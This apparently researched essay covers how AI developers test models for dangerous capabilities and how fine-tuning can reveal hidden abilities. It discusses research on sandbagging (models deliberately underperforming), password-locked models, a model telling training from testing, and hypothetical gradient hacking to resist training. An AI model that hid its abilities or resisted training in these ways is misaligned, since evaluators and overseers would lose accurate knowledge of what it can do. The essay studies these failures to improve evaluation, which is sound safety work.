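In 2023, Anthropic set out what it would do after an alarm. If the stronger security measures were ready, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests before resuming. If the model was close to the threshold, it would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its senior managers would consider deleting them.

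METR also thought that the right first response to an alarm would often be to pause and build a better test, because early tests are crude and pausing does little harm compared with acting on a false alarm. It recognized that a developer under commercial pressure could replace a test its model had failed with one the model would pass, so it wanted independent experts and, where possible, the public to scrutinize the new test.

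### Claude 3 Opus, 2024

Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 Opus are an early example of such a scheme in practice. *Model Card Claude 3*, published in March 2024, included the catastrophic risk assessments that the company had promised six months earlier. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it was following the policy's schedule and testing for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

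For autonomy, the 2023 policy listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic set the alarm level, which it called a "yellow line", at success on half of the tasks at least 10% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did not reach it.

To gauge what their elicitation might have missed, the company's teams also informally estimated how likely the model was to cross each line after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining (the main stage of training). They put the chance at about 30% for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the weapons lines and 5% for cybersecurity. If the three risks were independent, the chance of crossing at least one line would be about 53%. If they were closely linked, it could be as low as 30%. Tests were also three months apart, so by Anthropic's estimate an unchanged model had a substantial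 chance of crossing a line at the next check. The 2023 policy prescribed a response only for models that had already crossed a line, not for those likely to do so soon.

It is less clear how serious a crossing would have been. The policy described its tests as early warnings set below the real threshold, yet it defined the dangerous level of autonomy by the same 50% success rate that the later report used as a yellow line. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a company employee said that "yellow line" had at least sometimes meant the threshold itself, expressed as a test score. On that reading, there was no buffer between the yellow line and the dangerous level. By October 2024, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks with ones it believed gave a stronger assessment.

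### gpt-oss, 2025

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss describes a check that relied mainly on fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues asked how the model compared with others already available, how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily someone could achieve those gains after release. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to gather specialist data, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

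For biology, they trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning on specialist tasks while it had access to a web browser. They compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, and did worse on the other three main tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

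One of these tests was new and was designed to keep models from relying on memorised answers. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that could not be found online, then wrote questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. Fifty-two procedures passed quality checks, and 12 other experts answered questions about them to provide a human baseline.

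SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese model with published weights, when both could browse the web. The team did not fine-tune DeepSeek or the other open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. That supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little new risk, but it has less bearing on the absolute level of risk. Comparison with o3 was also an imperfect way to judge that level, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

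In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. Since the model could browse the web, they blocked websites that held solutions. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, which required chaining many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints.

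The team also tried other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but would risk detection on a live system.

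These results make it fairly unlikely that a little more of the same training would have made gpt-oss strong at hacking. They are weaker evidence of a limit on what the model could do. Many of the failures came from poor use of time, trouble with tools, and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues read these as limits of general ability that extensive training had already failed to remove. Under METR's guidelines, some of them would count as spurious, such as quitting with plenty of allowance left, and evaluators should correct these before accepting a score of zero. Wallace and colleagues also listed simple agent software and small training sets among the reasons they might have missed some of the model's capability.

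### What current system cards disclose

Developers usually report these checks in their system cards, but their summaries for the public mostly give conclusions. For example, Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, does not reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. It describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as no more capable than its most advanced models and less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

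The comparison for Sonnet 5.5 resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, in which a developer infers that a new model is acceptable because it scores below an older one already judged acceptable. With mostly automated benchmarks, this takes only days. But if evaluators failed to bring out a capability in the older model, the error carries over to their judgment of the newer one.

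Neither conclusion shows whether the evaluators trained the model in the dangerous skills or only removed its refusals and relied on prompts and tools. The rules do not specify this either, since the Forum's report treats extra fine-tuning as optional and Anthropic no longer sets a minimum. Anthropic says in its rewritten policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The gpt-oss study is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI did before publishing a model's weights in 2025, but not of what developers now do for models they keep on their own servers.

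The cards do disclose other things that affect how far to trust a score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners can use it. A low score from Fable 5 would be weak evidence of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic also investigated whether Claude Opus 4.5 could recognise an evaluation.

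Outside testers can add a second opinion, but they too may lack time. *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that METR and the research organisation Epoch AI tested the model before its release. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary calls the results a lower bound because the testers had so little time.

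Fuller disclosure is risky because a good account of elicitation is also a guide for attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned weights. A developer can still let outsiders judge its work without publishing the method. For example, it could test the same model on a harmless public benchmark, once with its own agent software and once with the best open-source alternative, and publish both scores.

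## How reliably does fine-tuning reveal a hidden capability?

To find out how much fine-tuning misses, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden abilities of their password-locked models without the password. They could measure how much of the ability each method recovered because entering the password showed what a model could do.

In tests where researchers deliberately hid a model's capability, fine-tuning usually recovered most of it when they had good examples to train on. It did worse with poor examples, and later work showed that it can miss a capability entirely when the training tasks differ from the task on which the model holds back. Capabilities hidden artificially may also be easier to recover than any that become hidden naturally.

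### Locking a model with a password

The method needs a strong model, which is good at the task, and a weak one, which attempts it badly. The researchers take a fresh copy of the model from which they made the strong one and train it to imitate both. If *x* is a problem, the training data pair:

- *x* with the weak model's answer
- password + *x* + password with the strong model's answer

The locked model learns to answer like the weak model by default and like the strong one when the prompt contains the password. The password was usually the innocuous sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples had some other phrase in the prompt, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so the model had to learn the particular password rather than react to any extra sentence.

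Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks. The models wrote programs to solve 3,837 coding problems, answered 12,500 maths problems, explained the mistakes in 3,726 pieces of faulty code, and took a general-knowledge test of 15,439 multiple-choice questions. The locked models had about 7 billion weights, and the weak model usually had 1 billion. The team used separate problems to lock the models, recover the abilities and measure the result.

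### Good demonstrations and poor ones

The team first tried supervised fine-tuning. For code and maths, GPT-4, a much stronger model, wrote the demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it many times, and using 512 recovered little more than using four. The multiple-choice test needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise.

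Training a locked model on one area of maths also restored its performance in the others. On the multiple-choice test, recovery across subjects was usually good but varied. Training on one subject could unlock another even when each had its own password. This may be because "give the correct answer" is simpler for a model to learn than "give the correct answer in biology".

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations did not fully recover the hidden capability, even when the team used more of them. Trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its own level with the password, because it had learned to imitate mediocre answers. Evaluators may face the same problem if they have no better source of answers than an earlier model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this problem weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests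 of Claude 3 Opus, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

A correct demonstration can still be unsuitable for the model being trained. When the task was to explain faulty code, training on the reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its level with the password, but training on the strong model's own explanations did. Through reinforcement learning, the strong model had learned to write explanations that scored higher than any it could produce by imitating the reference ones. Evaluators of a real model would not have such a strong model to supply demonstrations.

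The locks were also somewhat fragile. Training a locked model on the weak model's answers should have taught it nothing, but it slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. This suggests that almost any further training can slightly weaken a lock of this kind. The increase was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, so it does not explain the main result.

### When evaluators can only grade the answers

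Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for cases where evaluators have no good answers to show the model. In one, called expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. They repeated this 50 times, and the only feedback was whether each answer was correct.

This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining faulty code. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that could solve very few of the problems. It failed completely when the locked model had learned to produce random text.

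Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward, and the weak model's skill determines how often they occur. If a locked model succeeds once in ten attempts, 640 attempts will produce about 64 good answers. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the same 640 attempts have only about a 6% chance of producing even one.

Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a similar combination recovered almost all of the models' hidden performance. The demonstrations came from a weak model, which also graded the answers during reinforcement learning. This partly answers the worry about poor demonstrations, because reinforcement learning can bring out better performance than the demonstrations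 show.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because a model resists it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning still recovered the hidden capability.

### How closely do the locks resemble real hidden abilities?

Greenblatt and colleagues added their locks by fine-tuning models that already had the ability, which may have made the locks unusually easy to remove. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) had found that fine-tuning changes a model's existing abilities very little. When a model seemed to have lost an ability, a small amount of further training brought it back.

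To see whether deeper locks would hold, the team built very small models, with 18 million weights, and gave them a toy task. In each problem, the model had to apply some of 32 simple functions, in a given order, to a row of numbers. In the weak version, half the functions did nothing. The team locked some models after they had learned the whole task. It trained others from the beginning on the mixture of strong and weak answers, so they had no earlier unlocked state. Unlocking these models to the same extent took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of demonstrations. Locks added by fine-tuning were also harder to undo when the team had used more data to create them.

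Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which their models may differ from ones with naturally hidden abilities:

- The lock follows a simple rule about whether the password is present. A real model might hide an ability for other reasons, in ways that depend on the context much more intricately.
- A real model might never show the ability by chance. The weak models had trained to imitate the strong ones, so their answers gave reinforcement learning something to reward.
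- The hidden ability may be easier to reach than usual. The researchers had trained for it specifically, so good answers may have been closer to the surface than in a model that picked up the skill incidentally.

The last difference makes the results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary failures of prompting. A sandbagging model, much like the locked models, can already produce a good answer but withholds it. By contrast, if a model's knowledge of a subject has never been properly organised, it may need more training before it can use that knowledge.

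The experiments also don't cover developers who try to deceive an auditor by using techniques that make fine-tuning fail. They don't show what a model could do with better tools or after a large training run.

### A game with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the method under conditions closer to a real evaluation. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless given a password. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on what, without knowing how the red team had made them.

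The tests covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, simulated hacking challenges, and noughts and crosses. Of the two sandbaggers, Cedar imitated a much weaker model on a broad range of tasks, while Oak held back only on the hacking challenges. The honest models also had distracting features. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, Baobab used too many double negatives, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing but make it look larger.

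In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to release. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.1. It trained repeatedly on a single solution for each test and kept the version that scored highest.

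| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The percentages are the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. They were probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

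On every task where Cedar had been sandbagging, fine-tuning on one demonstration raised its score above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. For both models, a single demonstration of the right task recovered the full hidden performance.

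Telling the sandbaggers from the honest models was harder, because honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team still suspected it. Even the small model that the team knew was honest gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. Several models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

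Evaluators at a check-in can tolerate these false positives more easily than the blue team could. They mainly need to know how well the model can perform, and an honest model that improves by 10 points after one demonstration was either underperforming or has just learned something useful. The cause of the improvement matters if they also need to know whether the model is deceptive. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove sandbagging, by training on the evaluation task itself, than to detect it, and they recommend that developers concentrate on removing it for now.

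The game involved one blue team and two sandbaggers built from the same Llama model, so its results can't establish how often fine-tuning would succeed in general. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so the results also provide little evidence about open-ended work such as research, where good demonstrations are hard to write. Training on another model's solutions might also disrupt modern reasoning models' own ways of working through a problem.

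### Comparisons with other methods, and larger models

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with other methods of recovering abilities that had been deliberately hidden in models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but adding a signal to the model's internal activity could not. Only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code, so Hofstätter et al. recommended fine-tuning.

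Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, mostly using school science questions. Their method sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, about as much as fine-tuning did on each model. Fine-tuning therefore still worked on models more than four times the size of those that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, and Cedar and Oak extend the evidence to 70 billion weights. All of these models are small compared with the most capable ones.

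The new method takes less compute because it doesn't change the weights, but it needs an example of the model performing at its full ability. Le and colleagues got this from the password-locked models by entering the password. Evaluators who suspect that a model has a hidden capability would first have to find a situation in which it performs at its full ability. The method also failed on models with a more elaborate lock, which scrambles their internal activity differently each time they run.

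One result is less favourable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied which of a model's components stop working together when it sandbags. They used this to improve existing elicitation methods, including ones that change the weights. The improvement implies that ordinary fine-tuning had left some of the capability hidden in at least some of their tests.

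Artificial locks may also be too easy to break, which would make every method tested on them look more effective than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a 2026 finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most of the behaviours that researchers train into these test models.

### When should evaluators believe a low score?

Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model on a dangerous skill and it still does badly. Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, sets out what they would have to show before concluding that it lacks the skill:

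1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on the training tasks.
2. Holding back makes the model do worse by the measure that training uses.
3. When that happens, training removes the tendency to hold back, on the test tasks as well.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and the experiments support some parts of it better than others.

**The training task must bring out the same underperformance that the evaluators are looking for.** Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at noughts and crosses, because it had been holding back on all three. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. Because of this, the blue team lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, even though it really was holding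 back.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by collecting a large set of dangerous tasks and dividing them at random between training and testing. With enough tasks, any kind of underperformance should appear in both sets. But dangerous tasks take a lot of work to write. If evaluators divide ten tasks equally and the model deliberately underperforms on only one, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model would never be trained on it. Redwood Research gives collusion between AI models as an example of a skill that a model might selectively hide.

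Removing refusals may not expose the underperformance either. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to comply with harmful requests until refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on the other tests generally declined. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, found that such training did recover hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. The decline is evidence against relying on a helpful-only model alone, at least when the suspected underperformance is narrow.

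A capable model might also distinguish training from testing, because it reads answers written by others during supervised fine-tuning and its own answers during the test. It could then imitate the demonstrations faithfully in training but deliberately underperform when generating its own answers. One remedy is to mix human text into the model's answers at irregular points. The password-locked models provide no evidence on this problem, because their locks respond only to the prompt.

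**The measure must penalise the underperformance.** It did not do so adequately in the experiment with Llama 7B's answers. Training rewarded the locked model for resembling a mediocre model, so its best answers would have counted as mistakes. The same could happen with demonstrations from people who are worse than the model at the task. A similar problem arises if graders cannot tell excellent work from good work.

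Evaluators can compensate by taking more time than the model does, for instance by spending a week perfecting an answer that the model produces in five minutes. This helps less if people would not think of the best method for a model. On a set of research-engineering tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to work at a human pace might do worse. Reinforcement learning can discover such methods, but only if the model happens to try them during training.

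**The penalty must remove the underperformance.** The experiments are most encouraging on this condition. Training usually needs few examples to teach a model not to hold back, which is a simple lesson, much like teaching it not to refuse. One demonstration was enough for Cedar and Oak, and somewhat more data was enough even for the models locked from scratch. Redwood Research expects that a model's reason for holding back will often matter little, because training only has to suppress it.

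This can still go wrong in ordinary ways. Evaluators may obtain only a handful of demonstrations when the model needs hundreds, as on the multiple-choice test. A model might also hold back so rarely that it barely affects the training measure. If it holds back on one task in a thousand, its average score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, a drop easily lost in the noise. Missing this would be serious if success on a single task could cause great harm. Finally, a model that learns over weeks of use might have abilities that no short training run could reproduce.

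### Could a model interfere with its own training?

Redwood Research contrasts these everyday failures with a more exotic one, "gradient hacking", in which a model behaves in a way that steers how training changes it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had named this as the main reason supervised fine-tuning might fail to reveal an ability.

Hubinger's example is a hypothetical model that checks whether its goal is intact and fails badly if it isn't. Training estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors if all the other weights stayed the same, then makes the changes that should reduce those errors. Any small change to the goal would appear to increase errors, so training would not change the goal. In principle, a model could protect a tendency to hide its abilities in the same way.

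Such a model would need to understand its own workings in detail and be able to act on that knowledge reliably. Redwood Research doubts that the strategy would work, and suggests that developers could disrupt it by adding random noise to the model or training only part of it. Redwood is more worried about weak demonstrations, too little data and strategies that people would not think to demonstrate.

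*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, an online essay, draws evidence from research on tamper resistance, which aims to make a model's safety training hard to remove. One method repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive it. The researchers fully control the training process, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can still consistently undo their work. A model trying to protect itself could influence only its internal activity and outputs. If the researchers can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability would probably find it even harder.

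This argument is reasonable but limited. Tamper-resistance methods are new and may improve. Researchers usually apply them after the main training run, while a model with its own aims might emerge earlier. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has produced much more persistent resistance, although, according to the essay, a model probably could not use filtering to preserve hidden aims. The argument also applies only to supervised fine-tuning, and only to the abilities of current models, which may grow between checks.

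Experiments have shown that poor demonstrations and mismatched tasks can hide a capability, but there is no convincing evidence that any model has resisted supervised fine-tuning by gradient hacking. For now, the ordinary failures deserve more attention.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it?

Fine-tuning can also overstate a hidden capability. Oak's hacking score rose by 13 points when it received the password, but by about 35 after fine-tuning on one demonstration. The extra 22 points or so cannot have come from removing the lock, since the password already does that. The demonstration may have corrected an ordinary weakness in how Oak approached the challenges, or taught it something new.

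The score alone does not distinguish these cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise with more training data whether or not the model already had the skill. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), the same training procedure can stabilise something a model already does or introduce behaviour it would almost never have produced. Which of these happens depends on the content of the demonstrations, so that content is a better clue than the score. A demonstration that only shows the format of a good answer can teach little chemistry, but a thousand detailed laboratory protocols could teach a great deal.

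Another possible test is how much of the model has to change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment with Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights that was already known to express emotional distress. The researchers fine-tuned it through a small add-on, letting only a fraction of the add-on's weights change. Training 5% of these weights made the model express distress about as strongly as training all of them. The model needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, neither of which the researchers expected it to do already.

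The same pattern has not yet been shown to hold for dangerous skills. Expressing distress and mentioning birds are habits, and a habit may be much simpler than the ability to plan a cyberattack. If the pattern did hold, evaluators could compare how easily a model learned a dangerous skill with how easily it learned something known to be new, but a new skill that is easy to learn could still be mistaken for a hidden one.

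As with abilities that no prompt can reach, the distinction between teaching a new skill and drawing out an existing one matters less when an attacker has the model's weights, because the attacker can do both. It still affects who poses a threat, since drawing out an existing skill may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources could do it.

Users who can only send prompts cannot train the model extensively in virology. If evaluators do so and the model then exceeds the alarm threshold, they may have measured a danger that no such user could bring about. A model acting on its own aims could likewise use only the abilities it already has or can acquire while in use. In both cases, too much training can produce a false alarm. Customers who can fine-tune the model through a developer's service can teach it more than users who can only send prompts, but only as much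 as the service allows.

Redwood Research distinguishes between eliciting capabilities to estimate what a person could get the model to do and eliciting them to estimate what the model itself might do once it is in use. For the first purpose, a team of a hundred full-time contractors could probably get the model to do more than any likely group of lone terrorists could. For the second, teaching the model the dangerous skill would invalidate the estimate.

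Some skills are so easy to teach that training a model on them directly would reveal almost nothing about what it could already do. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could slip past safety testing by misbehaving only when the prompt mentions the year 2024. If they train it on exactly that task, it will probably succeed, but so would GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. They can avoid teaching the skill by making the training tasks less like the test, but they then risk missing a real ability, as happened with Oak, whose hacking ability stayed hidden until someone trained it on hacking.

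## Why are periodic checks better than none?

Fine-tuning can bring out most of what a model can do today if evaluators choose the right tasks, but it cannot show what the model could do with methods that nobody has invented yet. Test results therefore become outdated. If researchers publish a better way to fine-tune models, or someone writes better agent software, people may get more out of the same weights than the evaluators did. Repeating the tests does not prevent this, but it can limit how long a dangerous capability goes unnoticed.

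Joshua Clymer explains in an essay for Redwood Research why a single test is not enough. In a capability test, a red team (people who play the attacker) stands in for those who might misuse the model. The result is a safe upper limit on what those people could get the model to do only if the red team is at least as capable as they are. Evaluators can judge this by comparing the two groups' skills and working hours, but only if the model and its surroundings stay fixed. They cannot judge it for an open-ended future, because no red team can match everything the machine-learning community will invent.

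Clymer proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. Evaluators test the model under cautious assumptions about present conditions, rely on the result for a limited time, and test again as conditions change, so the red team doesn't have to anticipate years of research. Lone terrorists may learn a new fine-tuning method from a published paper, but the red team can read the same paper before its next round of tests.

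This works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer cannot contain the danger once the weights are stolen or published. Clymer also recommends forecasting how capabilities will improve, which matters because a developer must rely on the last result until the next check.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents a more formal version of the idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. In the paper, a safety case covers a limited "deployment window", and the developer might have to show, for example, that the chance of catastrophe during that window is below 0.1%. Extending the window would require a new assessment, much as nuclear operators have to renew their licences.

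If the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it must show that this will remain true until the window closes. Better agent software could undermine that claim. The developer can argue that any improvements will be too small to matter, or it can monitor them and reassess the model when necessary. The first argument becomes harder to defend as the window gets longer.

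### How far can a model get between compute checks?

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of effective compute. Evaluators set their alarm at 1/*b* of that level and test each time effective compute grows by a factor of *k*. In the worst case, they test a model just before it reaches the alarm level, and it passes. By the next test it has grown by a factor of *k*, so the highest level it can reach unnoticed is:

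*k* / *b* × the dangerous level

Anthropic's 2023 policy used *k* = 4 and *b* = 6, so the latest point at which a test would catch a model is about two thirds of the dangerous level. If that level is 600 units of effective compute, the alarm is set at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test catches it at 396. Its effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it became dangerous.

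Training that continues during the tests uses up this margin. If a training run uses compute at a steady rate, its total compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in half the time the run has taken so far. A run that reached the test after 60 days would use up the margin in another 30 days, about as long as METR hoped a thorough evaluation would take. A run that reached the test after 30 days would use it up in only 15.

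The same margin has to cover any capability that the evaluators fail to bring out. If weak elicitation makes the model appear to have half its actual effective compute, the alarm sounds at twice the intended level, and the worst case doubles from 2/3 to 4/3 of the dangerous level. The scheme can tolerate underestimating effective compute by a factor of at most 1.5, and only if training stops during the tests. Improvements in fine-tuning or agent software between checks reduce the margin further.

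If the interval and the buffer are both 6x, as in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, a model could reach the dangerous level just as the next test begins, leaving no room for weak elicitation or further training. Testing at every doubling with a 6x buffer would leave a threefold margin but require more tests. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, evaluators would need six rounds, compared with three if they tested at every 4x increase.

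The calculation treats capability as though it grew smoothly with effective compute, and a sudden jump between two tests could use up the margin.

### How long can a capability go unnoticed?

Checks on a fixed schedule limit how many months a new danger can go unreported. Suppose evaluators start a round every six months and take one month to finish it. If a new fine-tuning method makes the model dangerous just after a round begins, and the evaluators don't use the method in that round, they will start the next round six months later and report the danger a month after that. The longest delay is therefore seven months. If the method is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next round is three months, so the average delay is four months.

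This assumes that the first check after the change always finds the capability. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding it, and the chances are independent, evaluators will on average miss it once before they find it. Each miss adds six months, so the average delay becomes 10 months. In general, if *T* is the interval, *d* is the length of an evaluation and *p* is the chance that a check finds the capability, the average delay is:

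*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) + *d*

| Months between rounds | Longest delay if every check works | Average delay if every check works | Average delay if each check has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 13 | 7 | 19 |

If each check has a 50% chance of finding the capability, there is no maximum delay, because any number of checks in a row could miss it. But long runs of misses are unlikely. The chance of four in a row is about 6%.

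This result assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose instead that the evaluators' method always finds half of all dangerous capabilities and never finds the other half. The chance that any one check finds a given capability is still 50%. But if the first check misses it, every later check will too, until the method changes. The chance of missing it four times in a row is therefore 50%, and the average delay before finding it has no limit.

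Many known failures of fine-tuning would recur from one round of checks to the next. Taylor and colleagues' model Oak kept its hacking ability hidden when they trained it on a reasoning problem, and it would probably have done so again if they had repeated the training six months later. Demonstrations worse than the model's own best work will make the next round's results misleading too. Misses due to chance matter less, because evaluators can make more attempts within a single round.

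A check is therefore most useful when something about it has changed, such as the training tasks, the source of the demonstrations, the agent software or the people doing the work. Clymer assumes such a change, because the reason to test again is that methods have improved. A developer gains little from rerunning an old set of tests every six months.

### Early notice from fine-tuning

A check that only finds capabilities after they appear always finds them with some delay. Fine-tuning may also give early notice, because a small model fine-tuned on a task can show an ability that otherwise appears only in larger models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect to predict when a new ability would appear.

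Researchers studied tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain level of training. They took copies of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in its training, that still scored close to chance when prompted with a few examples. They then fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data for each task. The fine-tuned copies began to succeed at an earlier stage of training than prompting alone would have required, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still.

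The team described the shift with a curve:

*E* = *m* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E* is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a higher *E* means the ability appears earlier. The researchers found *m*, *α* and *C* by fitting the curve to their results. They then reduced *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

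Models with 7 and 13 billion weights had already passed that point, so the team could check the predictions. All four were close to the true values. To see how early the method would have worked, they removed the most heavily trained copies and tried again.

| Task | How much more training compute the ability needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 4.3x |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3.9x |
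| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9x |

On the first two tasks, the warning would have covered roughly one of Anthropic's fourfold intervals, but only about one doubling on the other two. A developer would not know in advance which kind of task a dangerous skill resembled.

The evidence is dated and comes from small models and ordinary benchmarks. One maths prediction failed, although the method succeeded with both less and more training. In a harder trial, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights, on difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion weights, and probably between 250 and 500 billion, but there was no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

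Snell and colleagues thought high-stakes decisions might need far more warning. OpenAI had predicted performance at a thousand times the compute, but only for abilities that smaller models had already begun to show. Snell and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning might work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They said they did not know why the shift happens. Fine-tuning might uncover an ability the model already has or speed up the ability's development.

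*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) later extended the range by giving models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Small models that would otherwise score close to zero then get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints increase. The researchers fit a single curve to model size and amount of hints, then use it to predict how a larger model will score without hints.

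In their best-known case, the researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 calculations to predict the maths score of one trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the prediction was within 3 percentage points. A conventional forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. The more accurate prediction relied on a stronger model, which could see the solution and helped choose each word of the small models' answers.

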